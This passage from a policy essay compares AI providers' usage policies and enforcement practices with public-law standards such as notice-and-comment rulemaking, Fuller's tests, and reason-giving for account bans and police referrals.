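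The new definition of high-risk use suggests a more specific reason. The definition covers advice to individuals and decisions about them, and a news article is usually neither. On that view, the old list mixed two problems, and the risks of automated publishing belong with the rules on deception. Anthropic has expanded those rules and now expressly forbids networks of sites that pose as independent sources to influence search engines and AI answers. But a ban on deception does not cover an honest publisher whose software gets a councillor's name wrong in a story about embezzlement, an error that human review might have caught.

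A public agency would have had to explain this change of position. Its duty to consider people who relied on the old policy would matter less here, because the change gives publishers more freedom and the people it disadvantages are mostly readers, who have no account with Anthropic and probably never knew the rule existed.

Anthropic has also changed who must meet its high-risk conditions. It first separated out specific high-risk uses in 2024. In its 2025 update, it explained that the conditions applied only when the model's output was "consumer-facing", and not to dealings between businesses. Since November 2026, they have applied to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation. A recruiter's shortlist that applicants never see was arguably outside the 2025 rule but is clearly covered now, so the recruiter may have new duties. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Claudes neue Usage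 Policy*, a German guide for product teams, that Anthropic says the duties themselves have not changed.

### When a legislature draws the classes

The EU's AI Act has its own high-risk list. Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its purpose appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

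| Task | Anthropic | OpenAI | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking job applicants | Qualified reviewer and disclosure | Human review | High-risk |
| Choosing a tenant for a private flat | Qualified reviewer and disclosure | Human review | Not listed |
| Pricing car insurance | Qualified reviewer and disclosure | Human review | Not listed (life and health insurance are) |
| Deciding whom the police investigate | Forbidden | Prior approval and human review | Generally high-risk; some profiling forbidden |
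| Publishing AI-written news | No high-risk conditions since November 2026 | No specific condition | Not high-risk, but a separate disclosure duty may apply |

The private lists are broader in places and already in force, but companies have a harder time exempting a system from the European list. A company can treat a system in one of the Annex III areas as low-risk if it poses no significant risk and, for instance, performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. This exemption is not available for systems that profile people. Before selling the system, the company must document why it believes the exemption applies and give that assessment to the authorities if they ask.

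Anthropic's exclusion for internal summaries resembles the European exemption for preparatory work, but a letting agent can rely on Anthropic's exclusion without writing anything down. If a rejected applicant complained a year later, nobody could tell whether the agent had considered the rule or had never read it. A short written record would take little effort, and Anthropic could check it.

The Act also lets the European Commission remove a use from Annex III only if the use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it does not lower the overall level of protection. Anthropic had no such test to meet when it dropped automated news. Article 50 of the Act still gives European readers some protection by requiring publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. Anthropic's old rule required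 both human review and disclosure.

### Sorting people by identity, age and place

Providers also sort users, most simply by checking their identity. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes verification prompts that may appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine checks. The user shows a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card to a camera and may have to take a live selfie. An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the images under Anthropic's rules.

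Most failed identity checks have a mundane cause, such as a blurred photo or an expired card. The user gets several attempts and can then contact Anthropic through a form. This procedure is reasonable for someone with a bad camera, but it helps less when a person's only identification is digital or a temporary paper card, because Anthropic accepts neither.

Anthropic may still ban an account after verification. Its listed reasons include repeated violations, use by someone under 18 and creating the account from an unsupported location. Banned users can appeal.

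OpenAI sorts ChatGPT users partly by estimated age. In January 2026, it began estimating whether users were under 18 from signals such as how long an account had existed and when its owner was usually active. It gives people it takes for minors a more restricted version. An adult it misjudges can prove their age with a selfie through Persona. This correction is quick and doesn't require disputing the rule, but it requires an adult to submit a face scan because their habits, such as being active late at night, resembled a teenager's.

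Rules based on location and ownership leave less room for correction. Anthropic supports only certain countries, and in September 2025 it also excluded companies more than 50 per cent owned by firms based in unsupported regions such as China, wherever the companies themselves operate. Cornelißen notes that the 2026 update clarified who is excluded because of location or ownership. A subsidiary in Singapore can show that Anthropic is mistaken about its ownership, but it cannot apply for an exemption if the facts are correct. Such a rule is consistent and easy to announce in advance, but it is crude because it treats a subsidiary's engineers alike whatever they are working on.

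### Programmes that relax safeguards

Verification programmes allow for more individual judgement. Security work needs them because the same code can be used to test a network or break into it, and automatic filters don't have access to the contract authorising the test. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes having a request to Claude blocked. The error message stated that the request appeared to violate the Usage Policy and linked to an application form. Helton was approved a few days later. Anthropic's current policy no longer treats a blocked request as a violation.

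Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities, and individuals can apply with photo ID and a description of their work. Red Team Access covers authorised simulated attacks and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a vulnerability). Only organisations can apply for this tier, and they can request access for up to 75 people. Specialized Access is for teams of up to 25 that test critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews applications for it with the US government.

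Anthropic's published criteria for Red Team Access are unusually concrete. A testing firm can qualify for consideration with a single proof in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE system, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Anthropic warns that meeting the criteria does not guarantee approval. Before the criteria were published, AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, guessed from the experience of early applicants, largely correctly, that Anthropic was looking for public work tied to a specific organisation.

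Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though it admits that Red Team decisions are taking longer. It emails the result to the applicant. A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. Anthropic does not offer an appeal or promise a reason for the refusal, so the applicant may not know which evidence was weak.

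In October, an earlier version of the same help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), listed five factors that might explain a refusal. These included the legal environment in which an organisation works, including the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access, and whether it mainly served military, intelligence or police customers. By early December, the page no longer included the list but had added the detailed evidence requirements. Firms can now prepare better paperwork, but this will not help a firm refused because of its country, and that firm may never learn the reason.

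Once approved, users have a clearer route for complaints. In September 2026, before the tiers existed, Anthropic sent a successful applicant a letter headed *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). It listed the kinds of work the filters would no longer block by default and those they would still block, such as building ransomware. Anthropic also offered a form for reporting false positives and promised that staff would review the specific block. It is odd that only approved users are promised a review, since someone whose whole application is rejected has more at stake than someone who hits one stray block.

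Anthropic also names a Life Sciences Verification Program in its Usage Policy, but leaves the eligibility criteria to the programme itself. OpenAI launched its equivalent for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity online, while companies could request access for whole teams through their OpenAI representative, which suits large customers that already have one.

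### A security tester under two policies

Suppose a freelance security tester has a furniture retailer's written permission to attack its website. She finds a vulnerability and asks Claude to write an exploit to prove that an intruder could read customers' orders.

Anthropic permits this in its Usage Policy, which exempts lawful security testing authorised by the system's owner. The filter may block her anyway, so she turns to the verification programme. As an individual she can get only Defense Access, which covers confirming vulnerabilities but not developing exploits, and her request may count as the latter. She also needs a separate approval from Anthropic because her work is for a client.

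She could apply for Red Team Access as a business. If her firm has a recent CVE credit in its own name, it has the necessary proof. Otherwise she must use the route for smaller firms, which requires a business registration at least a year old and at least two testers with offensive security certifications. A one-person firm cannot meet the second requirement. The retailer can't easily apply for her either, because Anthropic wants outside testers to apply themselves.

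If her firm qualifies, she faces a review of two weeks or more, then about another week for the client work. The retailer's test may be over by then. The programme normally requires that Anthropic keep session data to monitor for misuse, so she may also need the retailer's consent to that.

OpenAI's usage policy gives a security tester less to rely on than Anthropic's does. It forbids the "compromise, or breach of another's system", with no express exemption for authorised tests. She would argue that a test the owner has ordered is not a breach in the relevant sense. Trusted Access for Cyber suggests that OpenAI agrees, but she has to infer this because the usage policy does not mention that programme. If OpenAI suspended her, she could cite Anthropic's exemption as common sense in the industry, but not as a term of her own contract.

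Anthropic therefore gives her the clearer rule, which depends on whether the retailer agreed, but its programme mostly checks whether she has an established firm. This is reasonable because a criminal can forge a permission letter more easily than a year of business records and two colleagues' certificates. The two-tester requirement will still turn away some honest people. Anthropic could turn away fewer by letting a sole practitioner offer equivalent proof, such as a certification of her own and a client whom its staff can telephone.

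## How the rules are made and changed

A freelance tester could warn a provider that requiring two testers shuts out one-person firms, but only if the provider asks for comments before adopting the rule. American agencies usually have to invite public comment before they make a binding rule. Anthropic and OpenAI both rewrote their usage policies in autumn 2026. They announced the changes about a month ahead but do not seem to have consulted the public on the wording.

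### Notice and comment in American agencies

The procedure comes from section 553 of the 1946 *Administrative Procedure Act*, whose text the National Archives publishes. An agency first publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, citing its legal authority and setting out either the proposed rule or the issues involved. Any interested person can then send in written data, views or arguments. After considering them, the agency publishes the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later. Anyone interested may also petition the agency to make, amend or repeal a rule.

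Courts expect a fuller explanation than the word "concise" suggests. A notice in the Federal Register (2021) quotes the Supreme Court's statement that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments". The agency can still reject every comment, but it must explain why it rejected the significant ones, or a court may strike down the rule.

The same notice-and-comment steps apply when an agency amends or repeals a rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025). The Supreme Court has said that the procedure gives people notice of changes and a chance to be heard, and helps the agency avoid errors. Justice Clarence Thomas has quoted a description of it as an attempt at a "surrogate political process", because the officials who write the rules are unelected.

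The comparison between agencies and AI providers is weaker than it looks, however, because Section 553 exempts matters relating to the government's own contracts, grants and benefits. If a federal agency ran a chatbot and put a usage policy in its terms of service, it might not have to consult anyone. The argument for consultation therefore has to rest on how much these policies affect people rather than on the statute.

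Agencies also often skip the proposal stage. From 2003 to 2010 they did so for about 35 per cent of major rules (roughly those with a yearly economic effect of $100 million or more) and 44 per cent of other rules. They most often relied on the "good cause" exception, which applies when consultation would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI amend their policies

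Neither company's usage policy names its drafters. Anthropic's *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy* does credit Claude with simplifying parts of a related document, the company's consumer terms.

The companies say a little more about whom they listen to. Anthropic based its 2025 update on user feedback, product changes, new regulation and its own enforcement priorities. It drew on similar sources in 2026, when the misuse it had seen included state media outlets using Claude to run fake news sites. It separately says it consults outside experts when it identifies risks. OpenAI says only that it updates its rules as it learns how people use its systems.

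These are sensible sources, but the company chooses them, and outsiders can't see what anyone told it. The rules also affect people who aren't customers. Under Section 553, any interested person can comment. A similar consultation on Anthropic's high-risk list could have included rejected tenants, or readers of automated news, a category Anthropic dropped from the list.

Anthropic published its new policy on 8 October 2026, effective 12 November, giving users 35 days' notice. In 2025 it had given them 31. OpenAI published its new policy on 21 October, effective 20 November. That is exactly the 30 days that section 553 requires between publishing a final rule and putting it into effect. *We’re updating our Usage Policies* (OpenAI, 2026) confirmed that the old version would apply until the new one took effect.

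These were finished texts with fixed dates, and there is no sign that either company published a draft, invited comments or answered objections before the rules took effect. OpenAI summarised its changes in four points when it announced them. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), published after the changes took effect, repeats those points word for word and mentions no response from users. Both companies gave about as much warning as an agency would, but left out the stage at which the public can influence the rule.

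One change in Anthropic's policy would probably have drawn objections. Rijo found that the 2025 text let the company act "if we learn that you have violated" the policy, while the new text lets it act "if we suspect that you may have violated" it. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) used the word "discover". The new wording may only describe automated enforcement more accurately, since such enforcement always works on probabilities. The new text also adds warnings and limits to the list of possible penalties, and a warning seems a fair response to a suspicion. But the policy allows termination on suspicion too, and a customer could reasonably have asked Anthropic to reserve that for established violations.

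OpenAI introduced an approval requirement for services that resell direct access to its models. Resellers without permission had 30 days to get it, but OpenAI's announcement did not include a deadline for its own decision. OpenAI protected customers whose contracts already gave them express permission, which is close to what public law means by considering people who relied on the old rules. A smaller reseller that had never needed approval got no such protection. In a consultation, it could have asked OpenAI to let existing services continue while their applications were pending.

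Both companies keep good records of their policies. Anthropic leaves its old policies online, marked as replaced, and lists five versions since September 2023. OpenAI links to the previous version and keeps a changelog that goes back to February 2021. A user accused of breaking a rule last spring can therefore check what the rule was, and outsiders can trace changes in wording, such as the one from "discover" to "suspect".

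The changelog is less reliable about how much notice people had. OpenAI dated its 2025 entry 29 October, the day the policy took effect, but a copy of the policy shows it was already online on 3 October. The 2026 entry gives the publication date instead. Someone comparing the two entries would wrongly conclude that OpenAI gave no notice in 2025.

Anthropic also offers users email notice of changes to its usage policy, and OpenAI has a sign-up form. These notices work for a company with a compliance department, but they are unlikely to reach the person using a shop's chatbot.

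### Experiments in public input

Both companies have consulted the public about how their models should behave, which is a separate matter from these rules. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. A constitution here is a list of principles that a company uses to train a model. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online tool where people submit statements and vote on one another's.

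The organisers dropped statements with little support, merged duplicates and reworded the rest as principles. The resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half and put more weight on impartiality and accessibility. Anthropic then trained one small model on each. The two models did about equally well on tests of mathematics and language understanding, but the one trained on the public's version showed less bias across nine social categories, such as age and disability.

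The effect on Anthropic's products was modest. The company kept its own constitution for Claude, but in 2024 it added a principle from the public version, on respect for people with disabilities.

OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In 2025 it ran a "collective alignment" survey, in which more than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to contentious questions. OpenAI compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and found that the two mostly agreed. Where they differed, it drafted possible amendments, adopted some and explained why it had not adopted others. This is the closest either company has come to the reasoned answer that section 553 requires.

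Participants in these experiments considered how a chatbot should answer a question, but nobody asked them about usage policies, such as when a company should close someone's account. Still, the experiments make it hard to argue that consulting a thousand people is impractical.

A representative survey is useful for questions of value, such as how impartial a chatbot should be on abortion, but it would not be the best method for a usage policy. Few respondents would know that a rule about security testing excludes sole practitioners. An open call for comments reaches the people who do know, because they have a reason to respond, though it also attracts lobbyists. A provider could use a survey to decide what to forbid and open comments to find out whether its wording works.

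### Fuller's tests and the ban on cruelty to models

A company can improve a rule by consulting people about it, or by checking its text against the qualities that any rule needs if people are to follow it. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller set out eight in *The Morality of Law* (1964): rules should be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent with one another, possible to obey, reasonably stable and applied as announced. Fuller thought of law as governing conduct by rules, and he included the internal rules of clubs and universities, so his tests also suit a private company's policy.

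Anthropic's 2026 policy forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The clause easily passes several of the tests. It applies to every user, it is possible to obey, and it is prospective, since Anthropic published it five weeks before it took effect. However, Claude has been able to end persistently abusive chats since August 2025, so users could face a consequence for this conduct more than a year before any rule explicitly covered it. But losing a chat is much less serious than breaching a contract, and only the new clause makes the conduct a breach.

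The clause does less well on publicity because it omits limits that Anthropic stated elsewhere. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) quotes the company's announcement, which confined the ban to "extreme cases" of repeated cruelty with "no discernible purpose". The A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends*, a mocking article, quotes the exclusions: ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, and testing and research. A user who reads only the policy, the text that binds them, finds a broader ban than the one the company says it intends.

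Lack of clarity is the most serious problem. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) notes that Anthropic has set no precise threshold. Suppose a novelist spends three weeks making Claude play a prisoner under torture and never mentions the novel. The announcement protects dark creative themes, but it also matters whether the purpose is discernible, and hers may not be. Similarly, if a programmer insults Claude for two hours because it keeps breaking his code, his frustration may not count as the common kind.

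Fuller thought that lawmakers could often rely on standards from ordinary life, such as good faith, instead of precise definitions, because people already know roughly what those standards mean. Most people share a rough sense of what cruelty to a dog is, largely because they can see the dog suffer. They have no settled sense of what cruelty to a chatbot is, and Anthropic has not established that Claude can suffer. So users cannot find the limit by thinking about the harm, and they need more guidance from the text than they would from a rule about dogs.

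It is too early to judge whether the clause will be stable or whether it will pass the last test, that Anthropic applies the rule as announced. The announcement itself is not entirely clear. Tech Times UK reports that ending the conversation will remain the main form of enforcement and that Anthropic has not confirmed whether it might ban repeat offenders. The policy does not exempt this clause from Anthropic's usual penalties. Claude can also end chats only on Claude.ai and Claude Code. If someone is relentlessly cruel to Claude through another firm's app, Anthropic would have to either do nothing or use another penalty, which could be imposed on the firm.

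Anthropic could fix much of this by moving the exclusions into the clause and adding that it will end conversations before it acts against accounts. Commenters would very likely have suggested both changes.

### Urgent rules and later comment

The best argument against consultation is that it is slow. If criminals find a new use for a model, a provider can't spend two months collecting views on whether to forbid it. Anthropic says it will update its policy as technology and risks evolve, and Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reports that the company called the policy a "living document".

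AI providers usually don't need to change their usage policies urgently. A provider can block a new attack with its filters the same day without changing any rule, and the broad bans on fraud, malware and weapons already cover most new techniques. Anthropic said its old policy already prohibited the influence operations that prompted its new section on deception. Anthropic updates its policy about once a year, and OpenAI's changelog has nine entries for 2021 and 2022 but only five since then. Companies that change their rules this rarely, and then wait a month for the changes to take effect, had time to ask for comments on most of them.

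Anthropic could have taken comments for the first three weeks of its 35-day notice period and corrected the cruelty clause before it applied to anyone. Section 553's 30-day wait does not apply to a change that relieves a restriction. A provider making late corrections could likewise narrow a rule at once and give new notice only if it made the rule stricter.

Some changes will be too urgent for consultation, and American courts have had to decide when regulators may skip it. The 2016 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* describes a safety rule for air tours that the aviation regulator issued without consultation after seven helicopter accidents in a year. A court upheld it. A court rejected the energy regulator's interim rule requiring pipeline companies to give notice before they built, because the regulator offered no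 evidence beyond its own expertise that companies would otherwise rush to build before the permanent rule arrived. An AI provider that claims urgency could meet the same standard by describing the misuse it has seen, as Anthropic already does in its threat reports.

Advance notice can also cause the harm that a rule is meant to prevent. During the oil crisis of the 1970s, a court let officials issue price rules without warning because notice might have disrupted the market. Similarly, a provider that announced a new ban on training rival models with its outputs would give anyone planning to do this a month to collect as many outputs as they could. OpenAI's 2026 changes concerned such training, but the company described them as clarifying existing restrictions, so it presumably lost little by announcing them early.

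For these cases, agencies use an interim final rule, which takes effect at once while the public comments on it. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, recommends in *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption* (2024) that the agency explain why it could not wait, and that it take comments for at least 30 days, or usually 60 for major rules. The agency should then answer the significant comments and confirm, change or withdraw the rule. An AI provider could copy this process almost unchanged, and the workload might be small, since even the consultation on the Santa Clara Principles drew fewer than thirty detailed submissions.

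Agencies tend to leave interim rules in place. One analysis cited by the Congressional Research Service found that they never issued a final replacement for 69 per cent of interim rules under President Obama and 82 per cent in Donald Trump's first term. AI providers would have even less reason to replace interim rules with final ones, because no court is likely to make them respond to comments. An urgent rule in a usage policy should therefore expire after a set period, perhaps six months, unless the company has published its responses to comments and readopted the rule.

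## Telling users what was decided and why

A suspended user can be unsure which rule the provider thinks they broke, even if the provider published its rules well in advance. AI providers usually send a message when they act against an account, but they often name only a category, such as "cyber abuse", without describing what the user did.

### From automated flag to sanction

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for signs of violence on ChatGPT. Software scans conversations using classifiers, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares an uploaded file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. When the software flags an account, trained staff look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, escalate it or find a violation. If they ban the user, OpenAI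 may also close that person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

It is less clear whether a person reviews other kinds of cases. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, which covers violations generally, says only that the company's team "may review flagged content". So someone banned for spam or hacking can't expect that a human read the conversation, unlike someone banned for violence.

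On a November 2026 help page, OpenAI distinguishes warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures. Some warnings include a deadline for fixing the problem. The company can also stop a user from sharing a chat, or hide a custom version of ChatGPT from its store. It weighs the severity of the violation and the user's record. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes bans as a response to "egregious behavior" in very limited circumstances.

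Anthropic's process is similar, though it has published less about the part people play in it. According to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, Anthropic warns users if it believes their prompts violate the policy. For businesses that build on its models, warnings depend on how much violating activity it sees across the whole account, so a shop could receive one because of what its customers typed. Anthropic can also put an entire organisation on hold for "unusual activity", even if a member's own account is in good standing.

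Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) puts the number of accounts banned in the first half of 2026 at 11.4 million, up from the 1.45 million Anthropic reported for the previous half-year. That is about 63,000 bans a day, too many for staff to explain individually. Any explanation has to come from what the system recorded when it flagged the account, so if it stored only a category, the user will learn nothing more specific.

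### How sure the provider must be

Rijo found that Anthropic changed its policy from acting when it learns of a violation to acting when it suspects one. This change matters most to innocent users. Under the old wording, they could argue that the condition for a penalty had never been met, because Anthropic cannot learn of a violation that did not happen. Under the new wording, Anthropic can penalize them by mistake and still be following its policy.

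The practical change is probably smaller than that. Anthropic's consumer terms already let it cut off a user's access if it believed they had breached the terms. The new policy also lists warnings and limits, but Anthropic was already describing warnings as a possible penalty in January. Oddly, though, the company's documents, read literally, now require Anthropic to believe that a user broke the rules before warning them, but only to suspect it before banning them.

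Public law usually requires more proof for more serious consequences. American police can briefly stop someone on reasonable suspicion, but they need probable cause to arrest them, and a criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. Anthropic applies the same threshold across its range of penalties.

A simple calculation shows why one threshold is not enough. Let p be the probability that the user broke the rule, H the harm that a penalty prevents if they did, and L the loss it causes if they did not. The penalty does more good than harm when pH > (1 − p)L, which is the same as:

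p > L / (L + H)

Suppose that losing an account costs an innocent user $400. If banning a spammer prevents $100 of harm, the provider should be at least 80 per cent sure before it bans anyone for spam. If banning a malware author prevents $10,000 of harm, being 4 per cent sure is enough. For a warning that causes an innocent user $5 worth of worry and prevents $20 of harm, the provider should be at least 20 per cent sure. Suspicion is therefore a reasonable basis for a warning, or for an immediate suspension in a dangerous case, but a poor one for closing an account over spam. Reviewing a suspension quickly reduces the harm to an innocent user, which makes it easier to justify acting on weak evidence.

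Anthropic now accepts that a block does not "by itself" indicate a violation, which is fair because a filter for dangerous material has to catch some harmless requests too. But "by itself" leaves room for Anthropic to treat repeated blocks as evidence of a violation, and security testers are among the people most likely to be blocked repeatedly.

### What the messages contain

OpenAI has said two different things about its notices. In May 2026, it wrote that it "may notify you with details and reasons". On the November help page, it tells people whose accounts it has closed that they will find the reason in the notice they received.

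Posts on OpenAI's forum suggest that users are often given only a two-word reason, such as "Cyber Abuse". These are users' own accounts, and someone guilty of hacking would also claim to be innocent, but several unconnected people describe the same thing. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False "Cyber Abuse" Warning Email*, a subscriber called horiyuko157 had been building a tool for editing web pages and could not work out which activity had caused the warning. An OpenAI support worker guessed that the tool had resembled something malicious. He said that an appeal might not produce an answer either, because "detailed detection information may not always be available".

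In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter, tanwe, had pasted in the CVs of security specialists, which contained phrases like "exploit development". In *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive*, a developer, xiehysh, was on a team that had been scanning its own app for vulnerabilities. If these accounts are true, each user needed a different defence, but none could tell from the label "cyber abuse" which one to prepare. The recruiter had to explain that the text described other people's past work, the developer had to prove who owned the app, and the web designer only had to show that the accusation made no sense.

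In *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, a thread from the summer of 2026, two users reported losing accounts that OpenAI had already cleared for security work. OpenAI's staff replied that they were investigating a number of reported bans. One user later got an account back, and OpenAI admitted by email that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account. The email, as the user quoted it, included an apology but did not explain the cause.

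Sometimes the explanation a user receives contradicts the penalty. In *Account Deactivated*, a subscriber describes how OpenAI closed their account, which held more than 30 custom versions of ChatGPT, on 9 July. OpenAI first replied that the closure was an error and that it would restore access. Two days later, with the account still closed, it wrote that it was upholding its decision to issue a warning.

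Others report receiving nothing, including a user in the thread *What is the logic behind the account suspension?*. Someone who misses the email learns little by trying to log in. OpenAI's *Oops! You do not have an account* says the same error message appears for accounts the company deactivated and accounts users deleted, and advises people to check their spam folders. Anthropic does this better by letting banned users log in, reach the appeal form, and delete their account or export their data, although it may restrict the export depending on the violation.

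Anthropic's explanations can give just as little detail. In April 2026 it cut off access to Claude for Belo, a company where 60 employees used it in their daily work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that the email referred to the usage policy but not to any particular rule. Belo's chief executive, Patricio Molina, therefore could not have known which employee to ask about what had happened. He complained publicly, and Anthropic restored access after 15 hours.

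The best industry-wide comparison is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI developers on what they disclose. Between the 2023 and 2024 editions, the number of developers that said they justified enforcement actions to users rose from two of ten to seven of 14. This was progress, but the index measured what developers said they did, not the quality of their notices, so a developer could get credit for notices that explained very little.

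The December 2025 edition covered 13 companies, and the average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100. The researchers had changed many of their questions and added companies such as Alibaba and xAI, so the drop does not mean that notices got worse. It does suggest that the gains of 2024 did not start a steady trend towards openness.

### Referral to the police

The most serious thing a provider can do to a user is report them to the police. In 2025, as Al-Sibai reported for the website Futurism, OpenAI disclosed that it "may refer" a case to law enforcement if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. Many users were furious to learn that the company was scanning their chats for this purpose.

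The opposite mistake, failing to alert the police, then proved far worse. After the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, it emerged that OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 without telling them. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying he was "deeply sorry". Within days, OpenAI published a firmer commitment to notify law enforcement when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others, even if the user doesn't mention a target, method or time.

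Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not break that figure down by country, type of threat or outcome. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of the year, so the company now volunteers cases to law enforcement more often than governments ask for content.

OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to the case of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. They must have detained him around 20 June, so his case cannot be one of the 200 or so referrals from July to September.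 The case shows that a referral can matter a great deal, but it is not evidence of how accurate those 200 were.

The farmer's lawyer denies that the farmer is guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter, because a message that sounds like a plan may be an answer to ChatGPT's question about a story. But a suspect can ask for the replies only if he knows that someone has passed on his messages.

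OpenAI has not promised to tell users when it sends their chats to the police. It does say that a ban for violence makes clear to the user that they have crossed a line, and that it alerts parents by email, text message, push notification or all three when a teenager with a linked account seems to be in acute distress.

Immediate notice would be dangerous because it might prompt someone to attack sooner or destroy evidence, but notice can come later. Under US federal wiretap law, the target is normally notified within 90 days after the surveillance ends, though a judge can postpone this for good cause. An American bank is never allowed to tell a customer that it has reported a suspicious transaction, which suits financial investigations that run for years. Threats of imminent violence are more like the wiretap case because the emergency usually passes within weeks. OpenAI could tell people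 after a fixed period unless the police asked it to wait.

More figures should come in early 2027, when OpenAI plans to publish the first of its six-monthly safety reports. Rijo points out that the company has not committed to including referrals by country or the number of bans.

Child sexual abuse material is a simpler case. Anthropic's policy warns users that the company reports such material to the authorities, and OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* gives a similar warning. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house, and Anthropic sent 15,079. Of Anthropic's reports, 12,614 came from matching files against known images, which requires much less judgement than deciding whether someone means a threat.

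### Whether explanations change behaviour

Providers might explain more of their decisions if doing so made their own work easier, and there is some evidence from social media that it would. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert analyzed a sample of 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received an explanation when a post was removed had lower odds of a later removal than users who received none. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from human moderators, so automated explanations might be practical for a company that bans 63,000 accounts a day.

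This was an observational study, so some of the effect may come from differences between communities. For example, moderators who explain removals may also write clearer rules. In *Social media governance* (2021), Tom Tyler and colleagues found a similar pattern among Facebook users. People whose posts Facebook had removed were less likely to break the rules again if they thought the process was fair, and teaching people about the rules shortly after a removal also helped. The link with perceived fairness is harder to interpret, because people who respect rules may be more likely to think a penalty is fair.

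Explanations may also affect people who merely see them. In *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2024), Jhaver and two other colleagues analyzed 85.5 million posts from two Reddit communities. They matched users who had seen moderators explain a removal to someone else with similar users who had not. Those who had seen an explanation went on to post more. Posting more is a different outcome from obeying the rules, so this result extends the 2019 finding but does not replicate it.

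The study with the strongest design tested telling people the rules beforehand, rather than notifying them of a decision. J. Nathan Matias (2019) randomly assigned 2,190 science discussions on Reddit to display the community's rules at the top or not. Displaying them raised newcomers' compliance by about eight percentage points and also brought in more newcomers.

AI providers should expect explanations to improve users' later behaviour mainly after warnings and short suspensions, when users can still return and do better, just as a Reddit user whose post is removed can write a better one. After a permanent ban, there is no later behaviour on the account to improve, so the main reason to explain is that the user may be able to show that the provider got it wrong.

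### Whether explanations help abusers

The averages in these studies could hide a few determined abusers who used the explanations to avoid detection. Stevie Chancellor and colleagues (2016) found that after Instagram restricted hashtags that people used to promote eating disorders, users switched to misspellings such as "thyghgapp", and the variants became more elaborate over time.

But Instagram had not explained its filter to these users. They saw that one tag no longer worked and tried another. A fraudster can learn from a ban in the same way, and anyone who can open ten accounts can test what gets an account closed. Withholding reasons slows these people down a little, but it does much more harm to honest users with one account, who cannot experiment.

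A provider can avoid most of the remaining risk by naming the rule and the conduct but not how it detected the conduct. This is harder when the conduct is almost the same as the evidence used to detect it, as with a group of accounts that look harmless individually and suspicious only together. The provider may then have to say "coordinated use of several accounts" without identifying which accounts it connected.

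### Credit refusals and the no-fly list

American lenders have had to give reasons for decades, although they also worry about applicants gaming their models. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them that they can request these. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed its internal standards or didn't reach the required score. By this standard, a notice that an account "violated our policies" would be inadequate, and one that cited "cyber abuse" might not be much better.

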